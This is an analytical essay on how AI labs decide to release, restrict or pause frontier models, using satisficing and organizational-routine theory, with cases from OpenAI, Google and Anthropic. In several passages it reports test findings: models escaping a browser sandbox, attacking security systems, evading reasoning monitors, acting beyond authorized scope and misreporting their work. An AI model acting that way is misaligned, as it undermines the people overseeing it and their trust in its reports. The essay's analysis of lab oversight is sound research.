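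OpenAI declared Astra Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running it. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

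Under its framework, OpenAI sets a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. These thresholds are the most useful numbers for predicting a satisficer's next decision, but the September 1 announcement gives Astra's scores without them. A reader therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have been enough.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could have it do defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to trusted users later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026),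 OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI had introduced the model to its own staff in a similar way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report OpenAI published with the model, describes new alignment tests that could block internal use. After those tests, OpenAI restricted use for a period before letting more staff use Astra models as programming assistants.

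OpenAI released Astra with a known weakness. The model writes out its reasoning as it works, and OpenAI monitors this text for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

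An optimizer would have estimated how much another month of work on monitoring would reduce the risk, and compared that with what the company would lose by waiting. OpenAI's announcements include no such comparison, though the company may have made one privately. An optimizer might still have released the model just as OpenAI did. Blocking the most dangerous functions removes part of the danger and keeps most of the customers, so it is the best choice for labs with quite different views of the stakes.

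As OpenAI learned more about the danger during the episode, it demanded tighter security and stronger evidence that its models would behave. This fits poorly with a satisficer whose requirements never change, because the stakes seem to have affected OpenAI's decisions by changing its requirements. Simon allowed for requirements that change with experience, but an optimizer would also demand more protection for a more dangerous model.

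### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it had dropped the launch and gave no new date, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The decision concerned the public release. Some work on OpenAI's most capable models had halted a few days earlier, after an incident with a different model.

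Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it continued a project without asking permission, and it did not always tell the truth about what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also less inclined than before to give up on difficult tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify.

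A satisficer would reject such a model however persistent it was, because a high score on one requirement does not make up for failing another. Jain's "bar" fits this description. But Jain also spoke of a "trade-off" in safety and alignment, which sounds more like optimizing. Both may be accurate, because engineers can trade persistence against obedience during training, and managers can then hold the finished model to a minimum standard.

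OpenAI also had a good alternative, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. On September 29, the company added an appendix to Astra's system card on dots, a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI could therefore launch a new product with a model that had already passed.

An optimizer in this position might well have shelved the new model too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the existing model would keep earning 80 with a 2% chance of disaster, while the new one would earn 90 with a 3% chance. The extra 10 justifies the extra percentage point of risk only if a disaster would cost the lab less than 1,000. A satisficer that accepts at most a 2.5% chance of disaster would shelve the new model whatever a disaster would cost.

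The optimizer and the satisficer would disagree about a much more profitable model. If the new model would earn 200, the optimizer would release it unless a disaster would cost more than 12,000, but the satisficer would still refuse. None of these reports includes a sales forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held a more lucrative model to the same standard.

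## Aspiration levels set by rivals

The satisficing lab turned down anything that earned less than 75, and its managers had to get that figure from somewhere. Cyert and March gave a rule for how firms set such a target, or aspiration level. Each period, the new target is a weighted sum of the old target, the firm's own last result and the last result of comparable firms:

new target = a × old target + b × own last result + c × comparable firms' last result

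The weights a, b and c add up to 1. When a is large, the target changes slowly. When c is large, managers judge their firm mainly by how others are doing.

Suppose the lab's old target was 75, it last earned 70, and comparable labs earned 95. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 on these figures, the new target is 37.5 + 14 + 28.5 = 80. The restricted release earns exactly 80, so it passes. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the target is 84 and no option passes, because the restricted release and the delay earn too little and the full release breaks the 3% ceiling on the chance of disaster. Unless the lab finds another option, it must either lower its earnings target to 80 or raise its ceiling to 5%.

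| Weights on old target, own result, rivals | Rivals earn | New target | Options that pass under the 3% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 95 | 80 | Restricted release |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 95 | 84 | None |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 55 | 68 | Restricted release, eight-week delay |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 55 | 64 | Restricted release, eight-week delay |

The model is equally dangerous in all four rows, and each option earns the same as before. An optimizer would therefore make the same choice in each row, unless it learned something from the rivals' results about its own prospects, such as how much customers will pay. A bad year at other labs is enough to make an eight-week delay acceptable to the satisficer.

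Putting less weight on rivals may only postpone the conflict. Suppose the lab with the target of 80 chooses the restricted release and earns 80, while its rivals earn 95 again. Its next target is 40 + 16 + 28.5 = 84.5, which the restricted release no longer meets. If both sides' earnings stay the same, the target creeps up toward 89. The 3% ceiling has no such adjustment built in. (A lab may also have a target for safety itself, such as a maximum number of incidents, and react when it misses that one.)

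### Choosing whom to compare with

A firm can be doing very well and still miss a target of this kind. Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, gives the example of General Motors, whose share of American car sales fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still the world's largest carmaker and its profits were high, but its managers were used to better results and felt they were in a crisis. They opened a joint factory with Toyota, bought stakes in several Asian carmakers and created a new brand, Saturn. Their largest project, an automation program that eventually cost $40 billion, is harder to attribute to the lost market share, because the company had announced it in 1979, before the loss became an obvious problem.

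Cyert and March's formula doesn't specify which firms count as comparable. *Knowing Your Place*, a study of German soccer clubs between 1992 and 2004, finds that clubs watch two marks set by others, the level of the top clubs and the level below which a club can no longer count itself a member of its group. The mark closer to a club's own previous performance was particularly important in prompting it to change. By analogy, a leading lab would measure itself against the best model on the market, and a weaker one would ask whether it still belonged at the frontier.

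Managers also have some freedom to choose the target. Keum and Eggers (2018), in *Setting the Bar*, studied companies' annual earnings forecasts, which let them observe targets directly rather than infer them from behavior. Two earlier studies that also observed targets had confirmed that a firm's own past results and its rivals' results both influence the target. Keum and Eggers found that managers also adjust it for their own purposes. Companies with a lot of debt, which need to keep outside funders willing to back them, set more ambitious targets. Companies whose shareholders were small or quick to sell set more cautious ones, because missing a target would hurt the managers more.

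A lab that is raising money for computing power probably has the same reason to promise a lot. If it does, investors will later judge the lab by a target that its managers chose partly to attract investment. The formula is therefore best treated as a starting point that managers adjust, and an outsider who knows only the lab's past results and its rivals' will sometimes get the target wrong.

### Taking risks above and below the target

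The theory predicts that managers who miss their target will accept more risk as they look for a remedy, and that managers who beat it will avoid risk. Psychologists had found something similar in individuals, who gamble more readily to escape a loss than to increase a gain.

Other researchers expected the opposite below the target, because people under threat become rigid and stick to what they know. James March and Zur Shapira reconciled the two predictions by arguing that managers shift their attention between the target and the survival point, the level at which the firm fails. Suppose two firms both have a target of 80 and a result of 70. One would fail at 20, so its managers focus on the target and gamble to close the gap of 10. The other would fail at 65, so its managers focus on how close they are to failure and avoid anything that could make matters worse.

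A shipyard can be cautious by leaving its factory as it is. The cautious course is less clear for a lab close to failure, because a release might cause a disaster but a delay might lose it the next round of funding. The theory does not settle which of the two its managers would regard as the gamble. "Risk" also has two meanings here. Researchers who study firms measure uncertainty about a firm's own results, whereas capability thresholds concern harm to other people. A lab could take a large financial risk that endangers nobody, such as building a data center it may not need.

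### Radio stations, shipyards and mutual funds

For thirty years the theory had little empirical evidence behind it, according to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020). Greve tested it in a 1998 study of radio stations, comparing each station's audience share with its own past share and with other stations' shares. Both comparisons affected how often stations changed format. Stations became more likely to change format as their share fell, but a given fall had less effect on stations already below their aspiration level.

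Greve's book describes the same asymmetry more generally. Better results often cut a firm's rate of change considerably, while an equal decline barely raises it. Managers seem willing to believe that all is well until they have strong proof otherwise. A lab ahead of its target would therefore probably keep its existing release habits, whatever they are, and one that has fallen behind may react less than its rivals expect.

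*Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) tested the idea of a survival point by examining when 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders expanded their yards between 1974 and 1995, using 178 yearly observations. Expansion is risky because demand for ships fluctuates sharply and a specialized yard is hard to dispose of. A large company can survive many bad years, so its survival point should be further away. The smallest company had 538 employees at its low point, and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104 at its peak.

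Small and large companies behaved differently. A return on equity ten percentage points below the target was associated with an estimated drop in machinery of about 7% at the smallest company and an increase of about 30% at the largest. The result for small companies held on other measures too, but the result for large ones was weaker, and on some measures they did not react at all. Without the split by size, the data on overall expansion would have suggested that companies below their target take fewer risks, contrary to Cyert and March.

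Audia and Greve found these effects only when they compared a company's performance with its own past. Falling short of the other shipbuilders' average made no reliable difference. They suggest that managers saw their yards as too different from the others for the comparison to be useful, whereas radio stations resemble each other and react strongly to one another. Frontier labs are probably closer to radio stations, since they sell similar products to the same customers and publish scores on the same tests. This is an inference, however, and the shipyard study shows that firms do not always base their targets on rivals' performance.

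Both studies tend to treat change as risk, which can be misleading. A company can switch to a similar supplier with little risk, while changing nothing in a fast-moving market may be very risky. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015), in *Disentangling Risk and Change*, separated the two using data on 3,225 American mutual funds between 1980 and 2006. They measured change by how much a fund traded and how much it altered its sales fees and the concentration of its holdings, and risk by how much its returns varied. They then compared each fund with similar funds at other companies and with similar funds at its own.

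After accounting for comparisons within the company, Kacperczyk and colleagues found that funds that fell behind those at other companies made more changes but did not take more risk. Funds that fell behind others at their own company took more risk but did not, in general, make more changes. This seems to be because doing worse than competitors is a problem for the company, whereas doing worse than colleagues is a problem for the manager personally. Fund managers said in interviews that they could lose their jobs for performing poorly relative to colleagues, and the link between falling behind colleagues and taking risk was stronger in recessions, when new jobs are harder to find.

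The finding suggests that a lab losing to a rival won't necessarily become reckless. It can be expected to reassign people and drop some projects, but it may leave its safety rules unchanged. The finding also suggests watching teams that compete within a lab for computing power or promotion. Fund managers personally choose how much risk to take, though, while a team leader at a lab may need several other people's approval to take a risk.

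Another difficulty is that firms could show these patterns of risk taking without having aspiration levels. Keum and Eggers cite a simulation by Sakhartov and Folta in which managers who maximize produce the same patterns. A firm may take more risks after a bad year because it has learned that its current business is worth less than it thought.

### A race between pairs of participants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closer to AI, although its participants were individuals recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was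 further ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize.

Players who won or tied a race could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The more often they had chosen Unsafe, the more likely a setback was. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses: that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two in simple comparisons but not in the regressions. The prize may help explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single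 Unsafe move wins all 100 points, and the chance of a setback is only about 7% with a 60% maximum and 10% with a 90% maximum.

Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses that produced the more striking results. Their regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round on. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. In the simpler versions of the regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had done so. Participants whose first move was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe later.

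The ranking of the predictors depends on the statistical model. In the model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, a participant's own previous move was the strongest predictor, and the effect of the opponent's move narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The results only weakly support what the title says about falling behind. Being ahead made people less likely to choose Unsafe only if they had just played Safe, and this effect was barely significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The estimates give no sign that a lead made people more careful if they had just played Unsafe. In a simpler regression that didn't separate these two groups, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

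Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Participants who copied their opponents were also not necessarily following a target. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out which of four simple strategies would be stable among players who maximize their payoffs. At the 90% maximum, the only stable strategy was to begin with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. A player maximizing payoffs might therefore have played the same way as one who feared being left behind.

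A lab also differs from a person playing for points. It has staff who can object, a board, and written rules, and it rarely learns within minutes whether a rival has cut corners. In the game, the risk fell only on the player who took it. The experiment gives some reason to expect that people, including those who run labs, respond more to a rival's last move than to the size of the danger, but it is weak evidence about what the labs do.

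### The code reds at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several groups to work on AI products. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December that the company had to be more conservative than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose.

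In January 2023, the Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. A "green lane" would speed up reviews by the employees who checked whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February and opened it to the public in March.

Google's earlier results do little to explain this timing. Its search business had not collapsed, and it had been content to hold LaMDA back until a rival's product became very popular. The theory predicts this behavior from a firm that gives heavy weight to others' results. Google also went further than the mutual funds, since it planned to change its standard for acceptable risk as well as its projects.

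An optimizer would also have had good reasons to do the same. ChatGPT showed that people wanted such a product and would forgive its mistakes, which made a release more valuable and less embarrassing. Google did not publish a safety framework until May 2024, so the episode is evidence of how a rival can shift a company's general caution, but not of what happens to a capability threshold the company has already put in writing.

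Three years later, the positions were reversed. In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was postponing work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. According to the Journal, executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

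Like General Motors in the 1980s, OpenAI was still the market leader but was reacting to a rival that had gained on it. Altman mostly ordered a change of priorities, as the mutual funds did in response to outside competitors. Postponing an advertising project, for example, does not make a model more dangerous. The disagreement over GPT-5.2 is closer to a question of risk, but the employees reportedly wanted a better model, and the report does not say that they thought GPT-5.2 was unsafe.

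The code red was also less closely connected to the release than the dates suggest. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the additional resources had helped but were not the reason the model was coming out that week. It had been in development for many months. GPT-5.2 therefore resembles General Motors' automation program, which began before the problem it seemed to answer. At most, the code red could have affected the final work on the model and the release date.

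### Safety rules that refer to rivals

Several labs have written rivals into their safety rules, so rivals can affect the safety ceiling as well as the earnings target. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these frameworks for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in London. Thirteen organizations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk compared with competitors' models.

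The wording varies. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models with downloadable weights. Meta counts a model as crossing its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a provision for adjusting security levels if other publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security.

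OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

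Anthropic's rule began as an exception for emergencies. In 2023, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

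The companies' stated reason is that protections on one model achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. Anthropic wrote that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could reduce the risk only to a limited degree. The optimizer that faced rivals with similar models found little reason to stop on the same grounds. Williams and colleagues add a reason not given in any of the frameworks: safeguards take time and money, which a company may not want to spend if its rivals don't.

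In the numerical example, such a clause resolves the conflict that the rivals created. Suppose the lab's earnings target is 84, so no option meets both the target and the risk ceiling, and a competitor then releases a model with a 6% chance of disaster. A clause like OpenAI's might let the lab raise its ceiling from 3% to 5%, still below the competitor's 6%, and the full release would then pass. The competitor has both raised the lab's earnings target and given it a reason to relax its safety rule.

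Whether the clause permits this depends on how the two risks combine. If the only danger is that one group of terrorists will use whichever model is available, a second model may add almost no risk. But if each model could cause a separate disaster, for example by escaping its developer's control, the full release raises the total chance of disaster from 6% to about 10.7%. Accidents also become more likely as more people use a poorly protected model. Even for terrorism, Williams and colleagues doubt that the risks overlap fully, since a criminal may not know about the weaker model, may find it hard to switch, or may get further by using both.

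A lab also has to know what its competitor has done. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure their own models' abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not finished determining whether the model had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. A lab knows even less about a rival's model, and the rival may keep some of its protections secret. The lab could wrongly conclude that the rival is careless because it cannot see those protections.

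Williams and colleagues also worry that one developer with low standards could lead all the others to lower theirs, or that each could add a little risk until the total became large. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer offers some defense. If every lab had that requirement and obeyed it, none could set a new low by using the clause. But a developer without the requirement could still set the lowest standard, and the others could move a long way toward it.

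Having such a clause does not mean that a lab will use it. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its requirements for Astra.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under earlier versions, it had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause for that reason if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were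 racing ahead.

Theory gives the argument some support, since the leader is also the one that pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile. A company that does safety research may also do more good at the frontier than behind it. But the lead condition differs from older clauses such as OpenAI's, which depends on whether a competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic's new rule also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, and a competitor can remove that lead simply by building a better model, however well it protects that model. If several labs adopted the same condition and were roughly level, none would have to pause, even if all had crossed the same threshold.

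The condition also leaves room for judgment, because "significant" has no obvious measure. A lab might be ahead in programming and behind in biology, or ahead of every competitor except one. Keum and Eggers note that when managers have several possible comparisons, they can justify a target somewhat above or below the usual one. In experiments they cite, people playing a chief executive were more likely to compare themselves with weak performers when their own results were poor. A lab that wanted to avoid a pause would have to do the reverse and compare itself with its strongest competitor. In a close race it could do this truthfully, since a competitor has usually just released something better.

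## Standard operating procedures and safety frameworks

Before a lab can decide whether a competitor's conduct excuses it from a pause, someone has to test the model, report the result and know what should happen next. Cyert and March used the term standard operating procedure, or routine, for a learned, repeated way of handling a type of situation. In many hospitals, when a patient arrives with chest pain, a nurse records the heart's electrical activity within ten minutes and shows the trace to a doctor, without first considering other uses of the time. In a safety framework, a lab tries to write this kind of routine for dangerous models.

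### Leaders choose from what the organization can already do

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the political scientist Graham Allison applied Cyert and March's ideas about companies to governments. He expanded the argument in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. Allison compared several explanations of what the American and Soviet governments did in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. One treats each government as a single person who picks the best course of action, much like the optimizing developer. Allison's organizational-process model treats a government as a collection of loosely allied organizations, each with its own routines. Leaders can order only what some organization already has the people, equipment and training to do.

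Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted a quick, clean air strike on the missile sites. The Air Force would not guarantee that it could destroy every missile, and an attack large enough to prevent retaliation would have taken at least 500 sorties. Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

Allison also drew on a study of Pearl Harbor. By December 7, 1941, the commander of the American Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. An admiral who weighed this evidence would presumably have moved the ships out of harbor and sent up air patrols. Instead, the Navy did the same things it had done the day before. Allison concluded that the best predictor of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today.

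Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, objected that simple routines can produce behavior that is hard to predict. Chess has six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, but more possible games than anyone could ever play. In a repeated game, a player who always copies a partner's last move follows a simple rule but acts differently with different partners. Large sets of rules are also hard to predict from, because two rules may conflict and the conditions for applying them are often vague. For example, someone who had memorized the whole legal code still could not predict every judge's rulings.

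Bendor and Hammond also argued that Allison used too weak a version of the rational explanation, one that ignored how each government would respond to the other. The models of competing labs by Choi, Fudenberg and others include these responses, so a routine-based account of labs has to be compared with a stronger rational explanation than Allison's was.

### Rehearsed and unrehearsed stops

In the numerical case, the lab can release its model fully, restrict the release or delay for eight weeks. Suppose it has written procedures for both kinds of release but none for a delay. Somebody would have to work out who can order a delay, which teams keep access to the model and what to tell customers with signed contracts. If this takes two more weeks, and each week lowers the value of the delay by 4, the delay is worth 8 less. When the lab's loss from a disaster, L, is 1,500, the value of the delay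 falls from 53 to 45, and the restricted release, at 50, becomes the best option. Even a lab that always chooses the best option therefore has a reason to avoid a delay it has no procedure for.

At L = 3,000, the restricted release is worth 20 and the delay, including the two extra weeks, is worth 30. An optimizer would improvise the delay, but a lab that follows its routines would restrict the release as before because nobody brings a plan for a delay to the meeting.

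Now suppose the lab has rehearsed the delay. Whenever a test result passes the threshold, the release system locks for eight weeks while engineers improve the safeguards. At L = 400, full release is worth 80 and the delay 64, so the optimizer releases, while the routine-following lab waits and gives up 16. The behavioral account therefore predicts that a lab can carry out a rehearsed stop without anyone weighing the loss, and that a lab with no procedure for stopping tends not to stop even when the danger would justify it.

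Labs have built a few routines in which waiting is the default. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment-focused review before staff could use a new model more widely as an agent. This pause is short, but no one has to argue for it first.

Anthropic also had a response ready when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In October 2024, it had published non-binding plans for stricter protections (ASL-3), including filters that check requests and answers in real time and procedures for responding quickly when users bypass them. It applied these protections to Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that would require them. Allison's model would predict this of an organization with a prepared response, although an optimizer would also find caution easier to justify once the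 preparation was done.

In August 2026, OpenAI halted some work on Astra while it was still putting the necessary security requirements in place. This case fits the prediction about unrehearsed stops less well, because an unfinished procedure did not prevent a stop. The prediction therefore describes a tendency at best.

Some of the people who designed these policies cared more about preparation than about halting. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with the evaluation organization METR on the original idea in 2023, describes the policies as "forcing functions". If a company says publicly that a model needs certain protections, its staff will work hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. This can work even if the commitment isn't absolute. Anthropic kept that reasoning when it rewrote its policy in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's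 RSP v3.0*, the company now publishes a list of safety goals and accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

### Routines as truces, and how people change them

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), described a routine as a truce between groups inside a firm. A factory's foremen and machinists may both dislike the overtime rules, but neither side tries to change them because renegotiating might leave it worse off. Similarly, an AI lab's safety team might accept a threshold it thinks is too high, while the product team accepts tests it thinks are too slow. If so, the lab's safety framework should be hard to change, since any amendment could restart the argument.

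Anthropic's record gives this idea little support. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, as the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in less than five months. Many of the changes were small. Version 3.1 clarified what counts as AI doubling the rate of progress, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. Staff may still have treated the main thresholds as a settled bargain while they revised other parts of the policy, but Anthropic does not identify who argued for what in its public explanations.

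In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished the general idea of a routine from what particular people do each time they carry it out. They argued that people adjust a routine as they perform it and that some of the adjustments last. Feldman had earlier studied a university housing department whose staff kept revising how they hired, trained and moved students in, partly because they saw something they could do better each time.

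In the first year of Anthropic's safety policy, staff replaced the placeholder tasks it specified for testing whether a model could work autonomously. They considered the new tests stronger, although an ambiguous passage in the policy could be read as requiring a formal change first. An outsider who had read only the policy would have been wrong about which tests the lab ran, and would have had trouble telling whether staff had improved the routine or made it easier to pass.

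### From trigger to required action

A safety framework works as a routine only if each step leads to the next. The lab needs a trigger for testing, a test, a comparison of the result with the capability threshold, a report, a decision by someone with authority, and action based on that decision.

A safety framework needs a trigger for testing, because without a test the lab has no result to act on. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. It also required tests every three months, since a model can improve after training through fine-tuning and better tools.

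The tests were supposed to include a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. If the lab tests only for the danger itself, a model at 50 units passes, and the lab could train it to 200 before the next test. With a sixfold buffer, the lab looks for warning signs that appear at 10 units. A model at 9 units passes, but the next test comes at 36, after the warning signs appear and before the model becomes dangerous.

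In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges falling short on timing and the buffer. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It did not design the tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because it lacked techniques for confidently predicting how much a model would improve with more computing power. The company relied on observations and rough predictions instead, and judged that this posed minimal risk at the time.

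The tests seem to have been late because the rule was ambiguous. A comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the company's October 2024 revision, points out that the original wording implied a deadline for completing the tests, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take. Anthropic clarified the wording and kept the fourfold compute trigger, but it extended the testing interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

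According to the post, the revision created a new ambiguity because Anthropic promised to test "routinely" rather than to do a full assessment at least every six months.

A weak test can let a dangerous model through even if developers run it on time. Testers have to draw out the best performance a determined user could get, which researchers call elicitation. One technique is to give the model several attempts at a task and keep the best. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts will probably fail a single attempt and look incapable, but it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as this one. It considered the risk of seriously underestimating the model low and began tracking the gaps.

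It is also difficult to decide whether a result crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is unusually precise. It requires progress equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. But staff could confirm this only after those months had passed, so a halt that waited for confirmation would come late.

Anthropic has found other comparisons difficult to settle. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

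When a result is unclear, the outcome depends on the default, as it did with Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. At the previous launch, it had committed to writing such a report for every clearly more capable model, so this safeguard no longer depended on whether staff thought a model had crossed the threshold.

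At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders can decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, under the 2025 policy, the reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board and the trust. A report can affect a launch only if it arrives beforehand. If nobody has clear authority to stop a launch, a worried employee has to find someone who will, and meanwhile the launch goes ahead by default.

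The routine can still fail after a clear result and a firm decision if the framework doesn't specify the required action. Staff need to know whether "halt" applies to training, internal use or release, who turns off what, and what would allow the work to resume. Otherwise, the people in the meeting have to work out these details themselves.

### How twelve frameworks provide for a stop

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how fully companies had written these steps down. It assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analyzing and treating risks, another scored those on governance, and two more then checked the scores for consistency. A score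 of 0% means that the framework does not mention the practice, 50% that it covers it moderately but with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores on individual steps are more useful for predicting whether a company will pause.

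| Step | What the researchers looked for | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A regular schedule for tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, seven companies at 10% or below |
| Test | Elicitation that matches what a real attacker could do | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies at 0% |
| Comparison | Numerical capability thresholds | Eight companies at 10% or below |
| Report | Reports to senior management and the board | OpenAI and Anthropic 75%, xAI and Cohere 0% |
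| Decision | Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | Six companies at 75%, ten at 50% or above |
| Required action | A policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | Four companies at 50%, eight at 25% or below |

Most companies have described how they will decide whether to release a model, but far fewer have described how they would carry out a pause. Under the behavioral theory of the firm, this gap makes companies more likely to go ahead, because managers who conclude that a model is not ready have few set steps to follow.

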